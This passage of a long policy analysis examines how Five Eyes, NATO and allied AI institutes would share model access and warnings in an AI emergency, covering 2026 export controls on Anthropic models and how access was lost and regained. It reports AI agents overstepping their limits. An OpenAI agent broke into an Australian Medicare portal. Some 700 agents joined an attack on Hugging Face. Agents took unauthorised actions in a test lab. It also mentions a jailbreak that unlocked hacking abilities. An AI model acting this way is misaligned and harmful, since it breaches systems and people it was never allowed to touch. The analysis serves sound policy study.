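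CAISI's position is also uncertain, so an ally might not know which American office to call. In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, and a new national security memo left it out of a section on AI threats, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Two months earlier, officials had forced out its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days. Some blamed the administration's feud with that company. People who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, and a clearance will not protect them from that kind of suspicion. The government finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

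Britain's arrangement is less formal, at least in public. UK AISI belongs to a civilian ministry, but the director of GCHQ sat on the advisory board of the taskforce it grew out of. In February 2025 the government said the institute would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence ministry's science laboratory. The centre is a natural meeting place because it deals with hospitals and ports every day and can also draw on GCHQ's classified information. Britain has published no equivalent of TRAINS, with named members and tasks, and outsiders cannot tell how many of UK AISI's engineers could be admitted to GCHQ at short notice.

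### Getting the model and the intercept into one place

Even a team with all the right clearances might be unable to run the model on the classified networks that hold the secrets. These networks have no ordinary internet connection, so the team could not use the developer's online service. The team would need the developer to hand over the model's weights so that it could run them on its own machines.

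The machines would have to be large. Developers rarely disclose the size of their models, but if this one has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, it would take up a terabyte of memory, roughly what a server with eight top-end AI chips provides. One such server could run the model for a few investigators. Repeating six days of work by hundreds of agents before the weekend might take dozens of servers, and few classified sites are likely to have that many unused.

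The investigators would also need software that spreads the model across the chips, the tools the agents used to browse and run commands, and the exact version of the model that did the damage. If they got any of this wrong, the model might behave well, which would mislead them.

Governments can overcome these problems if they start early. In 2024 Microsoft installed OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies, after about 18 months of work. Los Alamos National Laboratory has since put OpenAI models on a supercomputer used for classified research. If the suspect model were already running at such a site, testing could begin on the first day, although the installed version might differ from the one the agents used. NATO would find it harder to prepare this way because of its limits on commercial clouds.

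It would usually be quicker to leave the model where it is. Intelligence analysts could write an unclassified tear-line, the developer's engineers could run thousands of trials on the company's own machines, and the analysts could carry the results back to the classified network. But the analysts might leave out a crucial detail to protect their source. Edwards reports that in March 2026 CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. This work might eventually make such exchanges easier.

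### Who benefits from the alliances' clearances

In a two-week emergency, the alliances' clearances would mainly help intelligence officers, military cyber specialists and any institute testers who already held them. The developer's engineers, independent evaluators and academics could get a briefing or a tear-line (a less classified version of a report), but probably not access to a classified terminal. Foreign nationals would be the least likely to get that access.

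How much this matters depends on where the evidence is. If the traffic to the rented server shows a foreign officer typing instructions, NSA, GCHQ and Dutch intelligence have people who can recognise it, and clearance reciprocity would let them work together that night. If the cause is a fault in the model's training, the evidence is in the developer's logs and on the Japanese disk, and a security clearance doesn't give access to either.

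## Did alliance ties secure access to models and warnings in 2026?

Even Britain, America's closest ally, could not always count on access to frontier models in 2026, regardless of its officials' security clearances. It tested several models before their release but missed at least one, and it had to lobby to keep its access. Australia, another Five Eyes member, did not learn for twelve weeks that an American company's AI agent had entered one of its government websites.

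### A British test and an American order

In April 2026 Anthropic let UK AISI test Claude Mythos Preview, which the company considered too good at finding security flaws for general release. It was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, though in only three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. UK AISI published its evaluation, so every ally could read it. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that month that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

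This was sharing at its easiest. The company cooperated, nobody was under attack and the findings were fit to publish.

On 2 June the White House issued an executive order that invited developers, without obliging them, to give the government 30 days to test each new model before they released it widely. The government reportedly wanted 90 days at first, but companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). RUSI, a London defence institute, points out in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the order lets the US government preview models before any other "trusted partner". A classified threshold determines which models qualify.

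So allies could still test American models, but only after American reviewers had. If those reviewers used all 30 days, British testers might not get a model before the public did. Because the threshold is secret, an ally would not know which models were under review unless the US government or the developer told it.

At first this did not harm Britain. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its newest model with extra safeguards. It offered Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards removed, to a limited group of organisations that defend computer networks. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords a week later that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have tested both before release.

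### Eighteen days in June

On Friday 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic received his letter at 5:21 pm Washington time, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

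Officials had learned of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that they feared would give users of Fable 5 the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic thought the technique worked only in one narrow case and that other models already on sale could do much the same.

Washington did this with export controls, laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of such controls against a particular frontier model. Letting a foreigner use a controlled technology can count as an export even if she is in California. In the invented case, the Indian engineer who knows the model best would have lost access to her own company's product.

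The government relaxed the ban in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Chatham House notes that all of these partners were American. At the administration's request, OpenAI was also limiting its new GPT-5.6 to partners that the US government had approved. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. GovConWire reports that Anthropic also made four commitments to the US government, including one on access to models before release.

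The controls lasted 18 days, four days longer than the emergency in the previous section. If agents built on Fable 5 had broken into the Dutch port on 13 June, British and Dutch investigators would have needed the US government's permission to run the model. But the directive also led to the shutdown of a frontier model worldwide within hours. That would have helped the port operator if the agents depended on the company's service and were not running on copies elsewhere.

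### Did UK AISI lose access in June, and was any ally exempt?

UK AISI almost certainly lost access to both models during those 18 days, although ministers never confirmed it. Most of its staff are presumably foreign nationals under American law, and Anthropic's account of the directive mentions no exception for government testers. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister who answered in the Lords on 16 June, agreed that the models were unavailable worldwide. She stressed that the institute had been able to test both, but that testing took place before their release.

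On 8 July Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, said the United States had "delayed our access" to certain advanced models in recent weeks. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, neither confirmed nor disputed this in his reply, according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Chatham House describes restrictions on foreign AI institutes as part of an American clampdown.

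UK AISI may not have lost access, because Anthropic said it had disabled the models for its customers, and a government tester is not an ordinary customer. Even if it did, it would have kept its notes and results. Those would be useful in an emergency, but investigators would need access to the model again to run new tests.

There is no sign that any Five Eyes government was exempt. The ban applied to "any foreign national", and the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were all American. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said her department supported putting the security of "international partners and allies" first, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. She apparently thought the order protected allies, even though it cut off their access. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration,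 was astonished that it wanted to ban Britain from using America's best models.

It is harder to tell whether the United States warned any ally beforehand. Lloyd said four days afterwards that her government was "in touch" with the Americans, but that doesn't show when they first spoke. Anthropic seems to have had almost no notice. Baroness Kidron, who questioned Lloyd, said the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. An administration in that much of a hurry probably did not call the Canadian and Australian governments that Friday afternoon, but officials could have done so without announcing it.

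Britain might also have warned the United States. Another peer said UK AISI had found ways round the models' safeguards before their launch. Lloyd did not say whether the institute had told Washington, or whether its findings included the jailbreak that alarmed the Commerce Department. She did say that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise British companies and regulators on the risks. Early access was therefore of practical use in Britain, even if Britain did not warn its allies.

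### Losing and regaining access in the autumn

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI, the Financial Times reported. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Comparable American organisations received the model. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, later wrote to Byrne that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

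Around the same time, OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so there was evidently no general ban on sharing new models with Britain. Anthropic may have been acting on its own judgement of what the US government wanted, but it gave no public explanation.

Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost that access days later because of the export directive. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September, about three months after Britain had tested it. Neither the EU nor Britain got access to the newest model, Mythos 5.1.

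On 22 September, both American companies launched new models. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked the companies not to share the models with UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, American reviewers may have finished reviewing GPT-6 Astra before UK AISI received it.

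The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who was in New York that week promoting UK AISI at the United Nations and meeting Trump. The leaders' personal relationship, supposedly one of the benefits of a close alliance, did not prevent the restriction or keep it out of the newspapers.

NDTV Profit reports that when Narayan announced the return of access on 12 October, he partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives had been able to talk. According to the Telegraph, as relayed by Reuters, American developers could now give Britain early access without angering the administration, but the account includes no obligation to do so. A month later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI still had no legal power to demand a model and depended on developers' goodwill.

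The Indian Express noted that Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so testing a Google model was weak evidence that the request had been lifted. UK AISI provided better evidence on 1 December, when it published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that this model and GPT-6 Astra had each taken control of a simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. The attack was easier because the simulated company had no human defenders, but the National Cyber Security Centre still told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

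| Month | Model | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Tested it and published results |
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Tested both before release; almost certainly lost access from 12 June until the restrictions ended |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Did not get it before release |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Tested it before release |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly had to wait for an American review |
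| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Was testing it by 12 October |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Published results; unclear whether it tested the model before release |

The testers switched off the models' safeguards to get the December results, as investigators would also want to do. None of these reports mentions access to a developer's logs.

### Twelve weeks before Canberra knew

On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, and Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, disclosed it publicly about two weeks later. He said the model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Business Standard calls it one of the first known cases of an AI agent going rogue and hacking a public agency.

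| Period | Length | Who is known to have been aware |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to some point in August | 44 to 74 days | Nobody |
| That point in August to 10 September | 10 to 40 days | OpenAI |
| 10 September to Albanese's announcement | About two weeks | OpenAI and the Australian government |

In the first period, an alliance could have passed on a warning only if an intelligence agency had noticed the intrusion independently. The heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued their joint statement about frontier AI on 22 June, four days after the agent got in. The Australian signatory presumably did not know that her government already had a case to investigate.

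The second period, when OpenAI knew about the breach but the Australian government did not, is the real test of the alliance. Five Eyes had secure links between Washington and Canberra throughout. Ministers from the five countries also met in Sydney that August to discuss AI and national security, possibly after OpenAI had discovered the breach. An American official who knew about it could have told an Australian counterpart informally.

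The dates do not show who told the Australian government or whether the US government already knew. If OpenAI called the Australian government directly, Five Eyes played no part and the company was responsible for the delay. A direct call may well be the best channel anyway, since the company can answer questions about its agent. If OpenAI told American officials in August and they waited weeks before telling Australia, the alliance failed to provide the kind of sharing it exists for. If American officials knew nothing until September, they had no warning to pass on before then.

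OpenAI was already in contact with the Trump administration, which had been approving its early users since June, but it may not have had to report the breach. Trump's new AI task force first said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to Reuters. Such a rule would have been less necessary if officials could already count on hearing about every serious case. Once it is in force, Washington should learn of a similar breach sooner, but allies will still depend on US officials deciding to tell them.

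The civilian institutes were also connected, through the agreement that Britain and Australia announced in May. In August UK AISI caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory, according to TNW. Australian officials could have learned from this that such behaviour was possible, but not that they should check the Medicare portal. There is no reason to think that British testers knew about the breach.

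### The attack on Hugging Face

News of the July attack on Hugging Face spread much faster. The company hosts AI models and data that developers worldwide use, so allied governments had good reason to want details, such as whether anyone had tampered with models their own agencies had downloaded.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, so allied governments could read about it then without any help from Washington. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. Before then, OpenAI apparently could not have told anyone this, the most important fact about the attack.

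This resembles Tuesday in the invented case, when the victims have evidence of an intrusion and the developer's engineers are still arguing about odd usage. Secure networks between governments would not have settled that argument, because someone had to compare the traces at Hugging Face with OpenAI's logs, and private companies held both.

A fuller explanation came only on 26 August, when METR's independent investigation appeared. It found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. An allied government that relied on published reports would have waited more than six weeks to learn this. Washington, OpenAI or Hugging Face might have briefed it earlier, but it is unclear from the published dates whether any of them did, or whether either company told the American government before telling the public.

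Hugging Face discovered that it was a victim and could warn people at once, but Australia did not know that it was one. The developer is the most likely source of a warning for a victim that has noticed nothing, but neither UKUSA nor any other arrangement described so far requires an American developer to contact a foreign government.

### Why Britain lost access, and how it got it back

On the simplest reading of these events, companies and American law control access, and alliances have little influence. In June a single letter from the commerce secretary excluded every ally. In September Anthropic decided who got Mythos 5.1, perhaps with Washington's wishes in mind, and the White House then asked both companies to make Britain wait.

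Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expects more of this. TNW reports that he considers any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". He reasons that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt by foreigners to govern American technology.

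But Washington also has a practical reason to want British help. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the American centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By November CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still had no permanent leader. If a small and unsettled American team has to review every new model first, allies may wait longer than intended.

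On a more hopeful reading, Britain's ties to the United States helped it recover. The White House's request became public in late September, and the administration reportedly reversed it within three weeks. Narayan described a long-standing relationship built on trust, and the Telegraph credited his lobbying for the reversal. The administration might not have listened to a country with weaker ties.

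That seems right, but the connections that helped were between politicians, officials and company executives. Intelligence agencies may have helped, though nobody has said so. Five Eyes membership was not enough by itself, because the announcement concerned only Britain. Australia, Canada and New Zealand are also members and have King Charles as head of state, but the reports mention no similar access for their governments.

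On balance, the first reading explains more. It accounts for every loss of access, including those that affected both Britain and the EU, while the second accounts for only part of Britain's recovery. Even that recovery was slow for an emergency, since investigators who had to wait two or three weeks for permission to run a model would probably get it after the worst was over.

However, these were peacetime disputes about commercial launches and who should go first. Washington might be much more cooperative if hospitals in several allied countries were under attack and it needed British testers. It might instead become more protective, especially if it suspected a foreign government was trying to obtain the model. The events of 2026 do not settle which is more likely, and some critics would prefer to make independent testing compulsory so that it does not depend on Washington's reaction.

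### What secret sharing could hide

Britain's government does not routinely say which models it is testing. Narayan told Parliament in January that it would not give a running commentary on this, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). UK AISI may therefore have tested models that no newspaper has mentioned, and the table above may understate its access.

The intelligence agencies may have shared much more. Chatham House notes that Anthropic's engineers reportedly help NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. NSA might have told GCHQ what the model could do, or let British staff see it in use, even while Anthropic was keeping Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. Washington might also have sent the other four governments a secret notice on the morning of 12 June.

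Such sharing would leave no public trace, so its absence from the record is weak evidence that it didn't happen. Britain's lobbying is slightly stronger evidence, since ministers would have had less reason to lobby if they already had everything they needed through GCHQ. But they might have wanted civilian access anyway, because UK AISI can publish its findings and advise companies in a way that an intelligence agency usually cannot.

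The same is possible in the Medicare case. But if NSA told Australia's signals intelligence agency about the breach in August, either the agency did not tell the officials responsible for the portal or the government knew before 10 September. A warning that stayed inside the agency would have counted as successful intelligence sharing, but the people running the portal would still not have known to look for the intruder.

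## Who would be left out, and what would that cost?

Only Britain, Canada and the United States belong to all three bodies. If Five Eyes took the lead in an AI emergency, six of the institute network's ten members would be left out. Six would also be left out if NATO took the lead.

| | Institute network | Five Eyes | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes |
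| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | No |
| France | Yes | No | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | No | No, but 23 of its 27 states are members |
| Japan | Yes | No | No |
| Kenya | Yes | No | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No | No |
| South Korea | Yes | No | No |
| New Zealand | No | Yes | No |

The network has not grown. In July 2026 UK AISI listed the same ten members that had met in San Francisco in November 2024.

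The EU is the hardest to classify as included or left out, because most of its governments have ambassadors at NATO but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI developers, does not. NATO and the EU have had an agreement on exchanging classified information since 2003, though the dispute between Turkey and Cyprus has long limited its use. The EU states outside NATO are Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta. Ireland matters more than its size suggests, because several American technology companies run their European business from Dublin and keep large data centres nearby.

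### What each absence removes

Singapore would be the biggest loss to testing. It has helped lead all three of the network's joint tests, and in 2026 its institute published advice on testing AI systems as opposed to models. The difference matters because the same model may be harmless with one set of tools and instructions and dangerous with another. According to UK AISI's summary, the advice covers how to build realistic test environments and how to measure both the result and the way the system reached it. Those tasks make up most of the work in the invented case. British and American testers could do them alone, but more slowly, and they would lose a team that starts work in the middle of the London night.

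Japan's contribution is partly linguistic, since it helped lead the February 2025 joint test in ten languages. NSA and GCHQ presumably have linguists who could translate any Japanese messages on the disk, but a translator may not know whether an odd phrase is a code between agents or just the way models write Japanese. Someone who has spent weeks reading such output might be able to tell at once. Kenya's testers might offer the same help with Swahili.

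Supply chains matter less in a two-week emergency than in long-term competition, because no factory can make a chip in that time. RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025) counts Japan among the allies that control key inputs for AI. Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, makes a similar case for Europe. She considers four ways AI might develop and finds two kinds of cooperation with the EU that would benefit the United States in all of them: compatible testing and standards, and a resilient supply of lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Both arguments are about cooperation over years.

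Data centres are different because the agents have to run somewhere. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempted American companies. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the aim was to stop Chinese firms from using such chips in other countries' data centres. If the rented server in the invented case is in Singapore, the police there could probably seize it that night with its logs intact, while GCHQ could at most break into it remotely.

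The EU would bring legal powers that UK AISI lacks. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, require access to a model for testing, order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least ten days before the Australian government did.

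The office also has staff who would know what to ask for, since it ran agents alongside Australia and Britain in the network's July 2025 hacking exercises. Its powers might still fail in practice, because a developer could receive a European order to hand over a model and an American order not to. In June 2026, an American order determined who had access. The two-day deadline also might not apply, since the port in the invented case is still working.

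The first person to find a disk like the Japanese one may be a technician in Nairobi or Jakarta, outside both NATO and Five Eyes. Those two alliances have 34 members between them, and adding the network, with every EU state counted, brings the total to 42. WannaCry reached 100 countries within a day, so at least 58 of those countries are outside all three bodies. Cyber response teams exchange warnings across alliance lines, so excluded countries could still raise an alarm. But Kenya's officials know some AI testers in other governments through the network and could call them, while Indonesia's officials may not know any.

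New Zealand's intelligence officers, by contrast, might receive the NSA's report within hours, but the country has no institute in the network and would probably have to ask Australia or Britain to explain it.

### The case for a small group

Five Eyes can convene faster than NATO because it can put five duty officers on a call at any hour. Gathering NATO's 32 ambassadors takes longer, and any of them can block a decision under the alliance's consensus rule. Five Eyes officials have also exchanged secrets for decades, so they know whose reports to believe, which saves time when the evidence is poor.

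A small group is also less likely to leak. If each member had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of *n* members leaked would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 10% for five members and 48% for thirty-two. If the secret is a way around a model's safeguards, a single leak could put it in criminals' hands.

The history of leaks gives some reason to doubt that calculation, which assumes that all members are equally careful. American insiders were behind two of the largest known leaks of Five Eyes material, Edward Snowden's in 2013 and Jack Teixeira's in 2023, and excluding Japan from the alliance did not prevent either. The number of people who can open a file probably matters more than the number of countries that receive it, so a report for a dozen named readers in ten countries may be safer than one that thousands of people can read in five.

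The evidence on trust is also hard to interpret. Five Eyes agencies send one another intelligence without waiting for a request, while NATO members choose what to contribute. We would expect this difference if larger groups were less willing to share. But the five countries also have a common language and wartime history, so the difference could be due to size, familiarity or both. NATO's ambassadors met on the day Russian drones entered Poland, so large groups can evidently talk quickly, even if they struggle to decide.

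There is still a strong case for sharing something like the Dutch intercept only within a small group, but a weak one for restricting a warning to reset passwords, because the warning becomes more useful with every country that receives it.

### Ways to widen the circle

The Five Eyes agencies already belong to larger groups. NSA documents that The Intercept published in 2018 describe a European one, SIGINT Seniors Europe, with 14 members: the five plus Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. It began in 1982 with a focus on the Soviet armed forces and later shifted its focus to terrorism. A Pacific group followed in 2005 and came to include Singapore and South Korea. Japan reportedly declined to join because it feared its participation would become public.

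These groups share intelligence only on particular subjects, whereas NSA and GCHQ exchange nearly everything. The agencies seem to have narrowed what they share as they let more countries in, which is some evidence for the small-group argument. The Dutch and British could use the European group on Tuesday night if it made AI agents one of its subjects. But they would still have no AI testers in the group and no access to the developer's logs, and Japan would be left out.

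NATO has four partners in the Indo-Pacific: Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. Singapore and Kenya are not among them. Leaders of the four have attended NATO summits since 2022, and in 2024 NATO announced joint projects with them on AI, cyber defence, disinformation and support for Ukraine. The ambassadors could invite a Japanese official to join them on Wednesday. She could not vote or call for consultations under Article 4, and NATO would still have to approve each secret before sharing it with her.

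AUKUS, a defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, covers AI and cyber as well as nuclear-powered submarines for Australia. Since 2024 the United States has let the other two receive much of its military technology without a licence. Relying on AUKUS alone would leave out Canada and New Zealand, the other members of Five Eyes, although the pact's members have considered inviting Japan into individual projects. The licence exemption also doesn't cover commercial AI models, and the American ban in June applied to both allies.

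A newer agreement does more to fill the gap in Asia. On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, a pact to protect AI supply chains and infrastructure. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) lists the signatories as Britain, Australia, the United States, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They include three of the four countries in the institute network that belong to neither alliance. Washington expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow, according to *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026).

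One of the five working groups proposed under the declaration would deal with AI security and resilience, which could cover emergencies. But the signers define the technologies they want to protect by what "hostile actors" could do with them, and an agent that breaks into a port because of a fault in its training fits that definition poorly. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* cites a source who cautioned against reading too much into the pact.

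Six days earlier, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway had signed a declaration on AI safety with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. This group therefore included developers, who hold the logs. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the signatories called incident reporting urgent and agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their tests in a shared repository. That promise does not cover sensitive findings, which investigators would want most. The French announcement gives no timetable and no penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in the meeting and argued for more exchanges between countries on assessing risks, but Japan was not on the initial list of signatories.

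The simplest way to include Japan in an emergency is to send it a tear-line, a version of an intelligence report with sensitive details such as sources and methods removed. Japan has agreements on protecting secrets with the United States, Britain and NATO, and since 2025 a Japanese law has allowed the government to clear officials and company staff to see secrets about economic security. Dutch intelligence could write a tear-line for Japan on Tuesday night. But someone has to think of including Japan, and nobody yet knows that it is a victim of the same model.

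Case-by-case release also depends on relations between each pair of governments. The four governments in the invented case form six pairs, and the network's ten members form 45. Any of those relationships can deteriorate. In 2019, during a trade dispute, South Korea announced that it would end its military intelligence agreement with Japan, and changed its mind only hours before the agreement was due to expire.

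### Emergencies that involve China

Allied governments could not end some emergencies by themselves, however well they worked together. If the AI model involved were Chinese, its developer would have the logs. If copies of an American model were running on servers in China, only the Chinese authorities could lawfully switch them off. And if runaway American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, so someone in Washington would need to reach them quickly and be believed.

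The United States and China have started to prepare for this. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two governments' announcements of the channel, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

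Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the United States and China need a habit of talking before they face such a crisis. They are probably right, but such habits are easily broken. American and Chinese officers have met under a 1998 agreement to prevent accidents at sea and in the air. The meetings stopped in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In an AI emergency during those 20 months, the two countries would have had one less established way to talk.

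One possible cost of an allied club is that China would become less willing to help. The day after the San Francisco signing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to "exclusive groupings" in AI, Tseng reports. But three days later Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that their countries should coordinate more closely to prevent AI risks, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither the pact nor the new American chip controls ended the talks.

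An intelligence alliance might do more damage than a supply-chain pact. If the NSA told Beijing that agents were running on a server in Chengdu, it would also reveal that it was watching the server. Chinese officials might spend the first day asking how the Americans knew. A warning from the developer or a civilian institute, based on the developer's own logs, would be easier to accept. Chinese suspicion is only part of the difficulty, since Trump said at the same summit that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI.

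*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether cooperation in each area could make AI more capable in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create an opening for sabotage. It rates shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI systems as less risky than joint evaluations or shared infrastructure. By that standard, much of the institute network's work would be hard to do with China, so using a civilian body would not automatically solve the problem of China's exclusion.

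Their protocols include a common definition of an AI incident and rules on who should hear about one. With these agreed, the people staffing the new channel would know when to use it. The United States has shared safety measures with a rival before. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because both countries would be safer if both had them.

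Countries outside both alliances can also seek help elsewhere. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Its stated aims are broad, and it is unclear whether it will handle incidents. But if Ethiopian officials found unfamiliar AI agents in a government network, they might well call the organization first. British officials would then hear about it only if China told the United States and the United States passed it on.

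## What changes when an AI emergency is treated as an intelligence or military matter?

If the governments in the invented case handed the investigation to the NSA, GCHQ and Dutch intelligence on Wednesday, they would gain secure networks and staff who are used to working through the night. The handover would also change who conducts the investigation and who is allowed to know what it finds.

### What securitisation means

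Political scientists call this kind of change securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A review of the research, *‘Securitization’ revisited*, quotes their definition, in which someone "uses a rhetoric of existential threat" and so takes an issue out of normal politics. For example, a minister might say that the country will not survive unless the government acts at once, and ask for powers or secrecy that people would otherwise refuse. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde kept the traditional view that security is about survival, but extended it from military affairs to politics, the economy, society and the environment.

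The theory applies whether or not the threat is real, as long as an audience accepts the claim. Critics have complained that it doesn't specify who the audience is. In 2003, for instance, Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public to support invading Iraq, but Parliament's approval was enough for the invasion to go ahead.

In a June 2026 RUSI commentary, Louise Marie Hurel applied the idea to frontier AI while the American ban on foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was still in force. She argues that national security officials increasingly decide who may use these models, when and on what terms. She points out that people now routinely call the models "capabilities", and that even independent evaluators are moving closer to national security bodies. Her best evidence is a comparison with the EU, where a published law gives the AI Office power to demand access, while the American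 threshold is classified. She accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security officials, but objects that outsiders cannot see or challenge the terms.

The June ban fits the 1998 definition only partly. The Commerce Department cited national security and allowed no public debate beforehand. But it relied on existing law, the controls lasted less than three weeks, and normal politics resumed after the decision, with technology executives openly asking for a reversal.

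Hurel also worries that focusing on the frontier will distract from basic protections such as login checks and resistance to phishing. The agents in the invented case have been copying passwords, which is a very old way to break into a network.

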